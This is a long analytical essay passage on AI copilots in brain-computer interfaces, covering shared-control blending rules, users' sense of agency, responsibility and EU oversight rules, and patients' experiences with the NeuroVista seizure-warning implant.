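Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that, for ethical reasons, many potentially lethal military decisions must not be left to an AI alone, and they propose collaborative BCIs to assist the people who make those decisions. A brain-only team would undermine that purpose, because the classifier could report "target" even if all eight operators pressed "non-target". People would remain in the loop as sources of data, but a second AI would decide which of their judgments counted.

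The operators would also find it hard to challenge the decision, because they cannot feel the five features the classifier uses or check whether it has measured them correctly. Its training requires cases with known answers, but the right answer may remain unknown after a real mission. The collapse in daylight shows how badly such a system can fail in the wrong conditions. Someone independent of its maker would have to test it regularly on new people, in each setting where a team uses it, and have the power to switch it off.

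Baker and colleagues also propose a better use, an "implicit dissent channel" that would detect when a team agrees but its members' brains show signs of conflict. It would then prompt them to think again, but the team would still make the decision. Most warnings from a classifier like the one tested on new people would be false, so the channel would suit decisions that can wait a few seconds and are worth reconsidering.

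A team could protect its independence by hiding the AI's advice from some of its members. Suppose only four of the eight see it. With individual accuracies of 92% with right advice, 44% with wrong advice and 78% with none, and errors that are otherwise independent, a majority vote would be right about 99% of the time when the AI was right and 74% when it was wrong. Baker and colleagues report close to the same accuracy, 99.6% and 78.8%, for confidence and brain signals combined. The researchers have not tested this arrangement, but it needs no electrodes, and anyone can check who saw the advice.

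## Brain-controlled devices with an AI copilot

In the drone experiments, an AI gave advice and a person still pressed the button. An AI copilot for a brain-controlled device influences the action more directly, because it adds its own command to the user's before the device moves. The user cannot feel this happen the way a driver can feel a motor turning the steering wheel.

Designers share control in this way because EEG is noisy. The signal may be too poor to guide a robot's fingers but good enough to show roughly which object the user wants, and software can then guide the fingers.

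### The UCLA system

Lee, Lee and colleagues tested such a system at UCLA with three healthy people and a man paralysed from the waist down (*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, 2025). Their 2024 preprint, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, explains how it works.

The user wears a cap with 64 electrodes and moves the cursor left, right, up or down by performing one of four actions. Healthy participants moved their left hand, right hand, both hands or feet. The paralysed man tried to move his left leg, right leg or both legs, and kept still for "down". Twenty times a second, a neural network analyses the latest second of EEG. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something through noisy measurements, then turns the network's output into a speed and direction for the cursor.

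People look where they want a cursor to go, so a decoder could score well by picking up eye movements instead of intentions. To prevent this, the researchers trained the network on a task in which the instruction "left leg" might appear at the top right of the screen. Afterwards, the network's output revealed the target's position only 8% of the time, no better than the 12.5% expected by chance.

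The cursor copilot receives the cursor's position and the decoded velocity, but not the EEG itself. It has a list of the nine places where a target can appear, without knowing which one the user is aiming for. From the cursor's path so far, it gives each place a charge between 0 and 1, and each charge attracts the cursor:

pull ≈ k × charge / distance

Here k is a constant. Near the centre of the screen, equal charges on opposite sides cancel, so the copilot has little effect until the path leads towards one target. The researchers trained the copilot in simulation, with an artificial user whose commands came late and often went far off course after a change of direction.

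The robotic arm's copilot is simpler. A camera and an object-recognition program locate the blocks on a table and the crosses that mark where they belong. The user steers the arm above the table. When the arm comes within 2.54 centimetres of a block, it automatically reaches down and grasps it. It releases the block in the same way when it nears a cross.

### What the copilot added

With the copilot, the paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many targets per minute, and Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports 2.1 times as many for the other participants. The copilot helped mainly with fine positioning. In the preprint, where the overall gains were slightly larger, participants did not reach the target significantly sooner with the copilot, but the median time between first touching it and settling on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05.

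In the first test with the arm, participants had to move one named block to one named cross. They had 40 seconds of steering time to pick it up and another 40 to place it.

| Participants | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Three healthy people | 25 of 80 | 63 of 80 |

Without the copilot, users had to hold the arm roughly in place for four seconds to trigger a grasp, which is hard with a noisy signal. The comparison is therefore between two ways of triggering a grasp, and doesn't show that the software understood what users wanted.

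Even with the copilot, the paralysed man failed more than two thirds of these trials. But when he had to move four blocks in a set order, 93% of them ended up in the right place, and he typically finished in about six and a half minutes. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he could not complete this task without AI. One important difference from the first test is that he could undo mistakes, for instance by putting a wrong block back.

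These results come from people whose signals the system could read. The researchers dropped two other paraplegic volunteers after one day of testing because their attempted leg movements did not decode well. Eduardo Fernández, a biomedical engineer who was not involved, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that its tasks did not simulate daily life. He also says that the AI helps without taking control away from the user, but whether that is true depends on how the system combines the user's commands with the AI's.

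### The blending rule

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the usual formula for combining them:

command = (1 − a) × user + a × copilot

The user has full control when a is 0, and the copilot has full control when a is 1. Suppose that a is 0.7, the user points right and the copilot points up, both at full speed. Writing each command as (right, up):

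command = 0.3 × (1, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 1) = (0.3, 0.7)

angle = arctan(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 67°

The device moves 67 degrees away from the direction the user asked for. If the user stops giving commands, it keeps moving up at 70% of full speed. If the user pushes straight down at full speed, it still moves up at 40% of full speed. Whenever a is above one half and the user and the copilot have the same top speed, users cannot stop the device by steering against the copilot, so they need a separate way to stop it.

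The user may not be in charge even when the copilot has the smaller weight. The UCLA cursor gives the user a weight of 0.6 and the copilot 0.3, which corresponds to an a of one third, but the copilot's pull grows as the cursor approaches a target. The table assumes that this pull equals the user's command at 8 centimetres and that the copilot's target always lies at a right angle to the user's direction.

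| Distance to the copilot's target | Copilot's pull, relative to the user's command | Angle between the user's direction and the cursor's |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 1 | 27° |
| 4 cm | 2 | 45° |
| 2 cm | 4 | 63° |

In this example, a user less than 4 centimetres from the target could not get away from it, even by steering directly away, unless the copilot's estimate changed. The estimate probably would change, because the copilot keeps receiving the user's decoded commands, but the copilot can only switch to another target on its list. The list was complete in the experiment, but a person at a real computer may want to point at something the software has not recognised as a target.

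Designers can also let a vary. Farhadi and colleagues describe systems that raise it when the software is more confident about the user's goal. This gives less help to users whose goals are unclear, but it also gives the copilot the most power when it is confident, even if it is wrong. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* blends speed and direction separately, so a designer could let the software assist with speed and leave direction entirely to the user.

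In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), from the same UCLA laboratory, the device carries out either the user's action or the copilot's at each moment, never a mix of the two. The copilot takes over only when its action is expected to do better across the user's possible goals. This makes a movement easier to trace afterwards, because a log can record whose command the device carried out.

### Implants and household robots

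Researchers have combined implants with robotic assistance for at least a decade. *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, for example, describes robot vision that helps people grasp objects with a brain-controlled arm. Implants provide a cleaner signal, so the software has to infer less about what the user intends.

*Brain implant helps paralyzed man move his hand and feel touch again*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a trial in which the user's own body is part of the device. A 42-year-old man with a spinal injury has two implanted arrays that record his attempts to open, close or rest his hand, and three that stimulate the touch area of his brain. Electrical patches then activate his forearm muscles, a brace helps bend two fingers, and AI steadies his grip. The decoder worked for more than five months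 without retraining, with up to 84.6% accuracy. He can drink from a cup and feed himself. When his grip tightens, the software may have made the adjustment, even though his own muscles carry it out.

AI can also improve an interface without being a copilot. UCSF Health's *How a Paralyzed Man Moved a Robotic Arm Using a Brain-Computer Interface* describes an implant whose AI adjusts to changes in the user's brain signals over time. This adjustment is meant to decode the user's commands more accurately, whereas a copilot adds something the user did not command.

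Other designs leave most of the movement to the machine. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reads the brain only once per task. The study used recordings from implants in monkeys and a simulated robotic arm facing three coloured cubes. Software converted a brief stretch of brain activity into a goal, and the arm then used its cameras to guide the lift. It lifted the intended cube in 81% of 132 scenes. When the researchers substituted brain activity recorded for a different direction, the arm's behaviour changed accordingly, which showed that the signal determined which cube it chose.

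Reading the goal only once per attempt keeps noise in the brain signal from disturbing the movement, but a misread goal then persists for the whole attempt, which could last about 23 seconds. The monkeys could not react to such errors because the arm was controlled using earlier recordings of their brain activity. In some tests, activity from before the cue to move was enough to produce a complete grasp, so such a system might act on a plan that a person was still considering.

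Stanford's NOIR robots require the user's confirmation. The original *NOIR* (2023) let people use EEG to direct a robot through 20 household activities, including cooking and cleaning. In the newer version, *NOIR 2.0* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the user chooses an object by looking at its flickering image on a screen and chooses an action by imagining a movement. The user confirms or rejects each choice by tensing their jaw. The robot then carries out the action. In a test with one healthy person and three tasks, the new version cut the average task time by 46% when it used the learning described below.

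NOIR 2.0 can also skip much of the brain reading. After one demonstration, a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, predicts the next object and action from pictures of the scene. It was right 83% of the time. The EEG decoders identified the object correctly 88% of the time and the action 61%, so if their errors were independent, they would get both right only about 54% of the time. The model therefore predicted what the user wanted more accurately than the decoders could read it from brain signals. This was partly because the tasks followed a fixed sequence, and the prediction would be wrong for a user who wanted to do something new. At 83% accuracy, a five-step task would have at least one wrong prediction about 61% of the time, so it matters that the user can reject them. Adding the predictions made one of the three tasks, pouring tea, slower.

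Users do not always want more help, even when it makes them faster. *SAPS* (2026) describes a man with quadriplegia who controlled a robot with large joysticks, not a brain interface. On a real robot, blending his commands with an AI's cut his times by 15.5% without changing his success rate. He still preferred direct control, though he was very experienced and a beginner might feel differently.

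Letting people choose when to delegate may be a good compromise. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) tested robotic steering of instruments through model blood vessels. The AI performed poorly by itself, but when operators handed it only the sections they chose, the success rate was slightly higher than when they controlled the robot directly. Operators kept the authority to decide and could use their knowledge of where the AI was weak.

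### Who acted?

Suppose the device in the 67-degree example knocks over a vase in its path. It would have missed the vase if it had followed either the user's command or the copilot's alone. The collision results from adding the two commands. This can also happen when both sides are being careful. If the user steers left around a post and the copilot steers right, an equal blend goes straight into the post.

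The user may also be unable to tell what went wrong. A cursor can drift upwards because the copilot pulled it there or because the decoder misread the EEG, and the movement on the screen may be identical. A log of the decoder's and the copilot's commands would show the copilot's share of the movement, but not what the user intended, because the only record of that intention is the decoder's output, which may itself be wrong.

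People may not sense when an action is not their own. Experiments suggest that the sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who performs an action, depends heavily on the result. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), Evans, Gale and colleagues had people use a brain interface and sometimes showed them a movement that differed from the one it had decoded. This usually weakened the sense of agency. But when the false feedback corrected a poorly controlled movement, participants could feel strongly that they had produced the corrected movement, and the feeling could even grow as the correction got larger.

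Wen, Yamashita and Asama found something similar with ordinary keys in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (2015). People steering a dot towards a goal reported a stronger sense of agency when the computer ignored their wrong key presses, even though it was discarding many of their commands.

People seem to keep their full sense of agency only up to a certain level of computer assistance. *I Did That! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in Their Own Actions* (2012), by Coyle, Moore and colleagues, measured agency indirectly, using the fact that people perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they really are. This sign of agency persisted when people had mild help pointing at a target, but declined when the help was stronger.

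A good copilot can therefore leave users feeling that they did the work. That feeling is welcome to someone who has lost the use of their hands, but it is a poor basis for oversight. In George and colleagues' study, drivers who felt more in control had also tended to react later when the automation failed.

Whether users notice a wrong inference probably depends on how visible its result is. The UCLA supplement records that an early version of the arm's software failed to pick up the correct block and took a wrong one about five seconds later, which anyone watching could see. Users are less likely to notice an outcome that differs from their choice but is still plausible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that users may rationalise such changes, an effect known as choice blindness. In the best-known demonstration, *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision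 Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Users might similarly fail to notice when an assistant opens a slightly different file or words a message slightly differently.

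### Who is responsible?

People usually hold someone responsible for an action if that person controlled it and could have known what would follow. Both conditions are weaker when a user and a copilot command a device together. The user controls only part of the movement and may not know how large that part is. The engineers are absent when the device moves, and a copilot trained by trial and error can move it in ways they did not plan. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

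One answer is that the user is responsible, as with any other tool, because they chose to switch the device on for a purpose. This is convincing when someone confirms an action such as "pick up the knife" and the robot does it, but much less convincing when a is 0.7 and the user was trying to steer away.

Another answer is to hold the manufacturer responsible. The manufacturer sets the weight, the list of possible targets and the distance at which the arm grasps, and can test the system before selling it. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software, supports this approach for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove. This helps victims get compensation, but it does not settle who is morally to blame, and a manufacturer could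 still argue that the user meant to do harm.

The weights measure shares of a movement rather than shares of the fault, so by themselves they don't justify assigning 30% of the responsibility to the user and 70% to the manufacturer. In the vase example, the user might have seen the vase when the copilot's camera could not detect it, or the other way round.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent the gap in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They require a system to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an action. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it. This person could be a designer or supervisor instead of the user.

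Responsibility should go to whoever had a real chance to prevent the harm. This is the most useful answer for a copilot because it can guide the design. A user who saw a proposal, had time to reject it and confirmed it carries much of the responsibility. If the blend of user and AI control left the user unable to stop the device, most of the responsibility belongs to those who chose that blend.

### What the rules imply for a joint command

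Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interpret, override and halt a high-risk system. This suits a program that recommends something and then waits, but a blended command gives the user no separate output to disregard, because the copilot's contribution is already part of the movement. To meet the requirement, a manufacturer could show the copilot's intended direction as an arrow, let the user set a to zero, and provide a stop control that does not depend on steering. A separate stop control would have mattered for the paralysed man in the UCLA study, whose four brain commands did not include "stop" and whose cursor moved down if he kept still.

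The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties in the uses it lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. The European Commission's plan of November 2025 would delay these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign competent people to oversee it, but this requirement does not cover someone using a device privately at home. A patient using a robotic arm at home would have the controls that Article 14 requires, but might be the only person overseeing the arm while also steering it.

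In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent, transparency, and protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought, and it warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. Under these principles, users who agree to have their brain signals read should not be assumed to have agreed to let a copilot change their commands. They should know when the copilot is active and how strongly it can act. Employers should not use the record of an operator's overruled commands to grade the operator, even though safety investigators would need that record after an accident.

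Bhattacharjee and colleagues' proposal goes further by giving the system fiduciary duties to its user, like those of a doctor or lawyer. They discuss a brain-controlled arm that detects the brain preparing a movement before the user is aware of intending it. A loyal system could become more sensitive to the expected command, but it would not move until the conscious intention appeared. By that standard, a version of NI-ACT for people should not start a grasp from preparatory activity alone. The system would also regularly check that its interpretations still matched what the user consciously intended. These checks matter more as electrodes wear out, because software may fill in the missing signals, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that such repair can turn into fabrication. The blend may then still give the user's command a weight of 0.6, even though software written by the copilot's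 makers produced part of that command.

The duty of care would require a system to hold back when it cannot read the user reliably. Kim's *Safe & Intelligent Brain-Robot Interfaces* presents a check for whether the brain signal is reliable and the intended action is physically possible. In the final test, the four brain-signal decoders were right only 33% of the time on average. The check correctly allowed or blocked commands in about 96% of trials and took less than a millisecond. It intervened in about two thirds of trials, so it made the robot safer mostly by stopping it from acting.

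A copilot for a patient's own arm should usually be loyal to the patient's wishes. The man in the SAPS study preferred direct control, and a loyal copilot would let him have it even though the result would be slower. An operator who supervises a drone or an industrial robot is there partly to protect other people. If that operator makes a dangerous mistake, a copilot loyal only to the operator would help carry it out. A copilot that could overrule the operator might prevent the accident, but it could also overrule an operator who was right. For these jobs, the copilot would also have to protect the people nearby, and someone other than the operator would need the power to stop both the operator and the copilot.

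## Patients who lived with an implanted advisory device

A good copilot can make people feel that they made a movement the software largely produced, but that feeling concerns one action at a time. Someone who lives with an implant for years might change more deeply and come to feel that it is part of them, as Musk hopes people will feel about AI. Researchers have looked for such changes in participants in an Australian trial of an implant that warned of epileptic seizures. The implant was a read interface that only gave advice, and patients decided how to respond to its warnings.

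### The seizure-warning trial

Many people with epilepsy spend less than 1% of their time having seizures, but fear of the next one affects the rest of their waking hours. The Seattle company NeuroVista tried to predict seizures with an implanted device. *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (2019), by DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, who worked on the device, describes how surgeons laid 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain and ran wires under the skin to a transmitter in the chest. A handheld unit received the recordings and lit up red when the risk of a seizure was high, white when it was intermediate and blue when it was low.

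The software could calculate 288 features of the recording. Engineers first collected examples of each patient's seizures, then chose the 16 features that best predicted them. Patients began to see the lights only if, on these recordings, the red light caught more than 65% of seizures and did better than chance. The comparison with chance is necessary because a light that is red at random for 30% of the day will be red during about 30% of seizures. A simplified version of the company's measure is:

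gain over chance = share of seizures during red − share of time red was on

Fifteen patients received the implant (Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013, *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system*). One had it removed early because it had shifted, and the software never became accurate enough for three others. The remaining eleven began using the lights. One had the device removed after an infection, and the other ten completed the four-month test. The table shows five of the ten, including Rita Leggett, who has since spoken publicly about the trial.

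| Patient | Seizures in the test | Share during red | Share of time red was on | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leggett, 49 | 3 | 100% | 3% | 97 points |
| Man, 44 | 3 | 100% | 31% | 69 points |
| Woman, 50 | 109 | 54% | 17% | 37 points |
| Man, 36 | 21 | 71% | 41% | 30 points |
| Woman, 51 | 49 | 18% | 11% | 7 points |

Both perfect scores rest on only three seizures. A random light that was red 31% of the time would catch all three about 3% of the time (0.31³), so the 44-year-old's result could conceivably be luck. For Leggett, the same chance is about 1 in 37,000. The 51-year-old woman's red light was close to useless, although it had passed the 65% threshold before she started using it. Six of the ten patients' red lights fell below that threshold in use. The blue light was more dependable, and seizures almost never came while it was on, but it worked well enough to be enabled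 for only five patients. NeuroVista also had to retrain many patients' software about every four months.

Patients had few independent ways to check the lights. Seizures often leave no memory, and patients' counts were unreliable. One patient estimated 7 seizures a month when the implant recorded about 127. Another estimated 5 when it recorded fewer than one, partly because some of the attacks had psychological causes. If patients took medication at a red light and no seizure followed, they couldn't tell whether the medication had prevented one or the warning had been false.

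### What six of the patients said

*Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the 15 patients. Five spoke in person for a little over an hour on average, and one answered by email. The questions were open-ended, and the answers fell under three themes: living with epilepsy, feeling in control with the device, and the device's effect on how patients saw themselves.

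| Patient interviewed | Feeling in control | Sense of self |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More in control | Not changed as a person, but more confident |
| 2 | More confident about trying things | Called the effects a natural result of the algorithm's development |
| 3 | No control | Felt different from everyone and became depressed |
| 4 | Ignored the device | Did not see it as an integral part of themselves |
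| 5 | More confident in some respects | Reported nothing |
| 6 | Able to do anything she wanted | "It became me" |

Patient 6's words match Leggett's in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a 2021 New Yorker article by Christine Kenneally. Leggett had suffered seizures since birth, apart from a few years in her teens, and had never felt able to trust herself. When the red light came on, she took medication and made sure she was somewhere safe. She could bathe and bake without fear. She told Kenneally that she and the device "were calibrated together" and became one.

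Patient 3 had coped with epilepsy by pretending it did not exist. The device, which she remembered as "always beeping and always red", made that impossible. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that it clashed with her self-image and worsened an existing tendency to depression. Hannah Galvin, who may be the same person, gives a similar account in Gulf News' *From 'magical' to 'rip it out'*. She had wanted to be a dancer and joined the trial at 22. The device went off so often that she thought it was broken, and she came to feel there was somebody in her head who wasn't her. According to both press accounts, the device was working properly and she was having about a hundred seizures a day. The highest rate in the published trial data is about 127 a month, though that figure may leave out very small seizures.

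Galvin's complaint about constant warnings is still easy to believe. In six of the ten patients who completed the test, the red light was on more than a quarter of the time. Leggett saw red for only about 22 hours a month, and her light was blue 88% of the time. The two women were therefore reacting to different experiences, since Leggett mostly got good news and Galvin was repeatedly reminded of an illness she had tried to ignore.

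### What "identity" means here

When researchers ask whether a device changes identity, they may mean a person's self-image, their feeling of being in control, or whether they are still the same person. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2025 review of the treatment's psychological effects, uses a definition close to the first meaning: an image of oneself and the world, built from self-knowledge, one's own actions and the actions of others. Galvin's self-image changed when she could no longer think of her seizures as brief interruptions.

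A patient's sense of control can change without much effect on self-image. Patient 1 felt more able to do what he or she wanted, but did not feel like a different person. Four of the six patients reported more confidence or control, the most common effect in the interviews.

A stricter question is whether the patient who leaves hospital is the same person who went in, so that earlier promises, debts and memories still belong to them. According to Kenneally, Gilbert believes that a new person emerged when Leggett and her device began to work together. The interviews don't establish that. Leggett remembered her childhood as her own, and when she said that she had "found" herself, she described the change as something that happened to her. A large change in self-image and control is enough to explain what she said.

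The definition of personality can also determine in advance whether a treatment counts as changing it. *Becoming more oneself?*, a paper on patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, discusses a definition that includes sensation and movement. By that definition, any treatment that stops a tremor changes the patient's personality.

### How much the interviews can prove

Six people are too few to show how common any of these experiences is, as Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge. The interviews also relied on memory. Leggett spoke to Gilbert in 2015, about two years after surgeons removed her device, so grief may have affected what she remembered. Nobody had interviewed the patients in the same way before surgery. Two of the paper's four authors had helped run the trial, so patients might have been reluctant to criticise it to them, though Patient 3 clearly was not.

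The trial's questionnaires showed no significant change in anxiety, depression, seizure severity or quality of life after four months. This does not contradict the interviews, because in such a small group one patient's improvement can cancel out another's decline, and the questionnaires were not designed to measure whether patients had come to feel that the device was part of them.

Gilbert himself has made the best-known case for caution, in work on deep brain stimulation, which treats conditions such as Parkinson's disease with pulses from implanted electrodes. Kenneally describes a 2006 French study in which 65% of patients had a marriage or relationship break down within two years of receiving a brain implant. Papers on the ethics of the treatment often assume that stimulation changes personality. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2021), in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes”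 bubble*, reviewed more than 1,535 articles and found very few first-hand studies to support this. They called the debate a speculative bubble, but still considered the possible changes a serious ethical concern.

Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, replied to an earlier online version of the review. They argue that the trials the review calls for might not show whether stimulation directly causes the changes. A patient who recovers after years of illness may leave a job or a marriage because recovery has given them new options, regardless of how the stimulation affects the brain. Gilbert suspected something similar about the French couples, whose relationships may have formed around the illness.

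The seizure-warning trial avoids part of this problem because the device did not stimulate the brain. Apart from any effects of the surgery, the patients must have changed because of what the lights showed them and how they responded. An equally accurate ordinary medical alert might have had the same effect on Leggett. This makes her case more relevant to AI, since a system would not need to alter someone's brain to become part of how they see themselves.

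Later studies describe such changes in more detail but don't settle how common they are. *What is it like to use a BCI?* (Kögel, Jox and Friedrich, 2020) reports interviews with nine people who used brain interfaces for medical reasons. They saw themselves as active operators of the technology, and using it affected how they defined themselves. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, a 2023 interview study, reports that patients felt more like themselves after treatment, and the researchers rejected the term "personality change" as misleading. A more recent account concerns the body more than the personality. Developments Today's *BCI Progress Is No Longer Just a Lab Story* summarises a 2026 magazine feature in which Scott Imbrie, an early implant user, remembers shaking hands through a robotic arm and feeling the contact as if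 the arm were his own.

First-hand evidence remains scarce. A 2025 review, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, covered 77 publications. Of these, 65 were commentaries, literature reviews and similar texts, ten were interview studies, and only two contained original quantitative data. Starke, Basaran Akmazoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, found that even interview studies tend to neglect agency, self-perception and identity. Experts who know the patients' accounts also disagree about them. The Day quotes Judy Illes, a co-author of the six-patient study, as saying, "I don't believe these interventions change who a person is."

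Of the six people in the study, only Leggett described coming to feel merged with the advisory device. Her case is good evidence that this can happen, but we can't infer much from it about how often it does.

### Losing the device

NeuroVista spent about $70 million on the technology and the trial, then failed to find more investors. In 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her the device had to be removed. Without the company, nobody could help her if the battery ran out, a wire broke or the site became infected. Her husband asked whether he could do anything to prevent the removal. Six years after the operation, she wept when Kenneally asked about the device, and said she missed it. *Consent in flux* describes a "Patient R", whose history matches Leggett's and who said she had lost "a part of me".

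Ian Burkhart lost an implant for a similar reason, according to Gulf News. He is paralysed from the shoulders down, and the implant let him move his hand by controlling electrodes on his forearm. The trial's funding ran out after seven and a half years, and he had the implant removed in 2021. He was sad to lose it, but he had used it only in the laboratory, a couple of times a week, and his scalp had become infected. The difference from Leggett suggests that people depend less on a device if they don't take it home.

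Both had joined trials of experimental devices, whose participants commonly agree in advance to have the implant removed at the end. *Consent in flux* questions how much weight that agreement should carry, because nobody can know before surgery what it is like to live with the device and depend on it. The paper accepts that the original consent may be valid, but argues that doctors should ask again once the device has become part of how the patient acts. It also proposes that leaving a study should not automatically mean agreeing to removal. The distinction is sensible, but it would not have saved Leggett's device, because she needed a company to maintain it. For a right to keep an implant to be of much use, someone must also set aside money for batteries, repairs and retraining.

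These problems could soon affect more people. In March 2026 China became the first country to approve an implanted BCI for routine clinical use, a system that helps people with paralysed hands. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (2025) calls for a halt to implants in healthy people until researchers understand their effects on the mind. It asks whether a manufacturer should keep its property rights in a device and its software once they have become part of someone.

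An operator who supervises an AI system could be less independent if the same company supplies both the system and the implant through which the operator senses its state. If the operator reports a serious fault, the company might withdraw the product, and the operator would lose something that feels like a part of their body. That prospect could discourage reporting even if the company never threatens anyone. An employer could reduce the risk by buying the interface from a different company, keeping it at the workplace, and guaranteeing its maintenance even if the AI system is shut down.

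### Whether people doubt a device that feels like part of them

Someone who experiences a system as part of the self may be less willing to doubt it or switch it off. This is an inference from the interviews, which did not test whether patients noticed the device's mistakes. The closest case comes from another trial, of deep brain stimulation for depression. Kenneally reports that a woman became suicidal after receiving the implant but refused when her doctors wanted to remove it, because she believed she had not yet had the chance to experience all its benefits. Her emails to Gilbert seemed rational to him, and she may have had good reasons. Still, her case shows that a person can want to keep a device that others think is harming them.

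Leggett's behaviour only partly fits the inference. She grieved for her device, but she had turned off its beep because it was too loud, and she left the handheld unit behind on her wedding day. At least in her case, years of relying on the device did not leave her helpless without it. Since losing it, she has learned to recognise a feeling that comes before a seizure, sometimes with her husband's help. She takes medication when she notices it, and her seizures have stopped.

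She may also have trusted her device simply because it was one of the best in the trial. It would be more worrying if the 51-year-old woman whose red light caught 18% of seizures had felt equally merged with hers, but no published interview can be matched to her. Distrust can be mistaken too. Galvin thought her device was broken when, according to press accounts, it was reporting seizures she didn't know she had. She complained about it and felt that nobody at NeuroVista took her seriously.

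A user who feels joined to a device might instead notice a change in it sooner than someone who glances at a screen, just as people quickly notice when something is wrong with their own leg.

An experiment could decide between these possibilities, but it couldn't use seizure warnings, because a false blue light could get someone killed. Volunteers could instead spend several weeks doing a harmless sorting task with advice from a machine. Half would get the advice through a wearable that they wore all day and that adapted to them, and half would read identical advice on a screen. The researchers would regularly ask both groups how far the system felt like part of them. The volunteers would consent in advance to some false advice, and at an undisclosed time the researchers would lower the accuracy from 95% to 80%. With 20 pieces of advice a day, average daily errors would rise from one to four.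 The researchers would measure how many days each person took to notice, and whether they switched the system off when they would lose something by doing so.

The inference would gain real support if people who felt merged with the system took longer to notice the errors, or noticed them and kept it on. Random assignment would show whether the wearable caused the difference, and keeping the advice identical would rule out that people had grown attached to a device because it gave better advice.

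## Could an operator literally have a machine's experience?

Rita Leggett felt that she and her seizure-warning device had become one, but the device almost certainly had no experiences for her to share. The closest known case of shared experience in the strict sense is between two sisters, with no machine involved.

### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in October 2006, are joined at the head, which happens in about one birth in 2.5 million, according to The Week's *A bond like no other*. Their brain images also show a thin line of tissue between their brains. Their neurosurgeon called it a thalamic bridge because it connects one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus lies deep in the brain and handles signals from every sense except smell.

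In *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (2020), the philosopher Tom Cochrane collects observers' reports. Tatiana can say what is in front of Krista's eyes when her own are covered, and Krista can do the same for one of Tatiana's eyes. Each can tell where someone is touching her sister. Tatiana likes ketchup, but Krista finds it unpleasant when Tatiana eats it and tries to stop her. Tatiana can move Krista's right arm, and Krista can move Tatiana's left leg. The girls also say they talk to each other in their heads.

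Krista and Tatiana's pains seem closely linked, though not always in the same way. In one documentary scene, Krista says her sister has a headache, and then both howl together. When asked which of them gets the headache, Tatiana says both do. But after Tatiana landed hard on her buttock while sledging, Krista later said that she had felt it but it hadn't hurt her, although both girls had cried.

All this evidence is informal. When Cochrane wrote, no scientist had published a thorough first-hand study of the twins. The main sources were television documentaries, whose makers choose striking scenes, and newspaper articles, above all The New York Times' *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind* from 2011. Some of the claims would be easy to check. Cochrane suggests asking the girls to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud together. If they were guessing at random,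 they would match once in a thousand attempts, and twice in a row once in a million. Sisters who have always lived together may favour the same numbers, so an experimenter would need many trials. Even a perfect score would show only that information passes between them, not whether a headache they both report is one pain or two.

### One pain or two

Cochrane doubts that the twins have a single mind, because they like different things, one can sleep while the other is awake, and each seems to control limbs that her sister does not. That leaves the sharing view, on which some conscious states literally belong to both girls, and the divergence view, on which each girl's states are always her own, however similar they are to her sister's.

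A musical example shows how sharing could work. Suppose both twins hear the note D, one with F sharp (a major third) and the other with F natural (a minor third). The D could be a single experience that is part of two different wholes. Nobody would hear the F sharp and the F natural together, even though each is heard with the same D.

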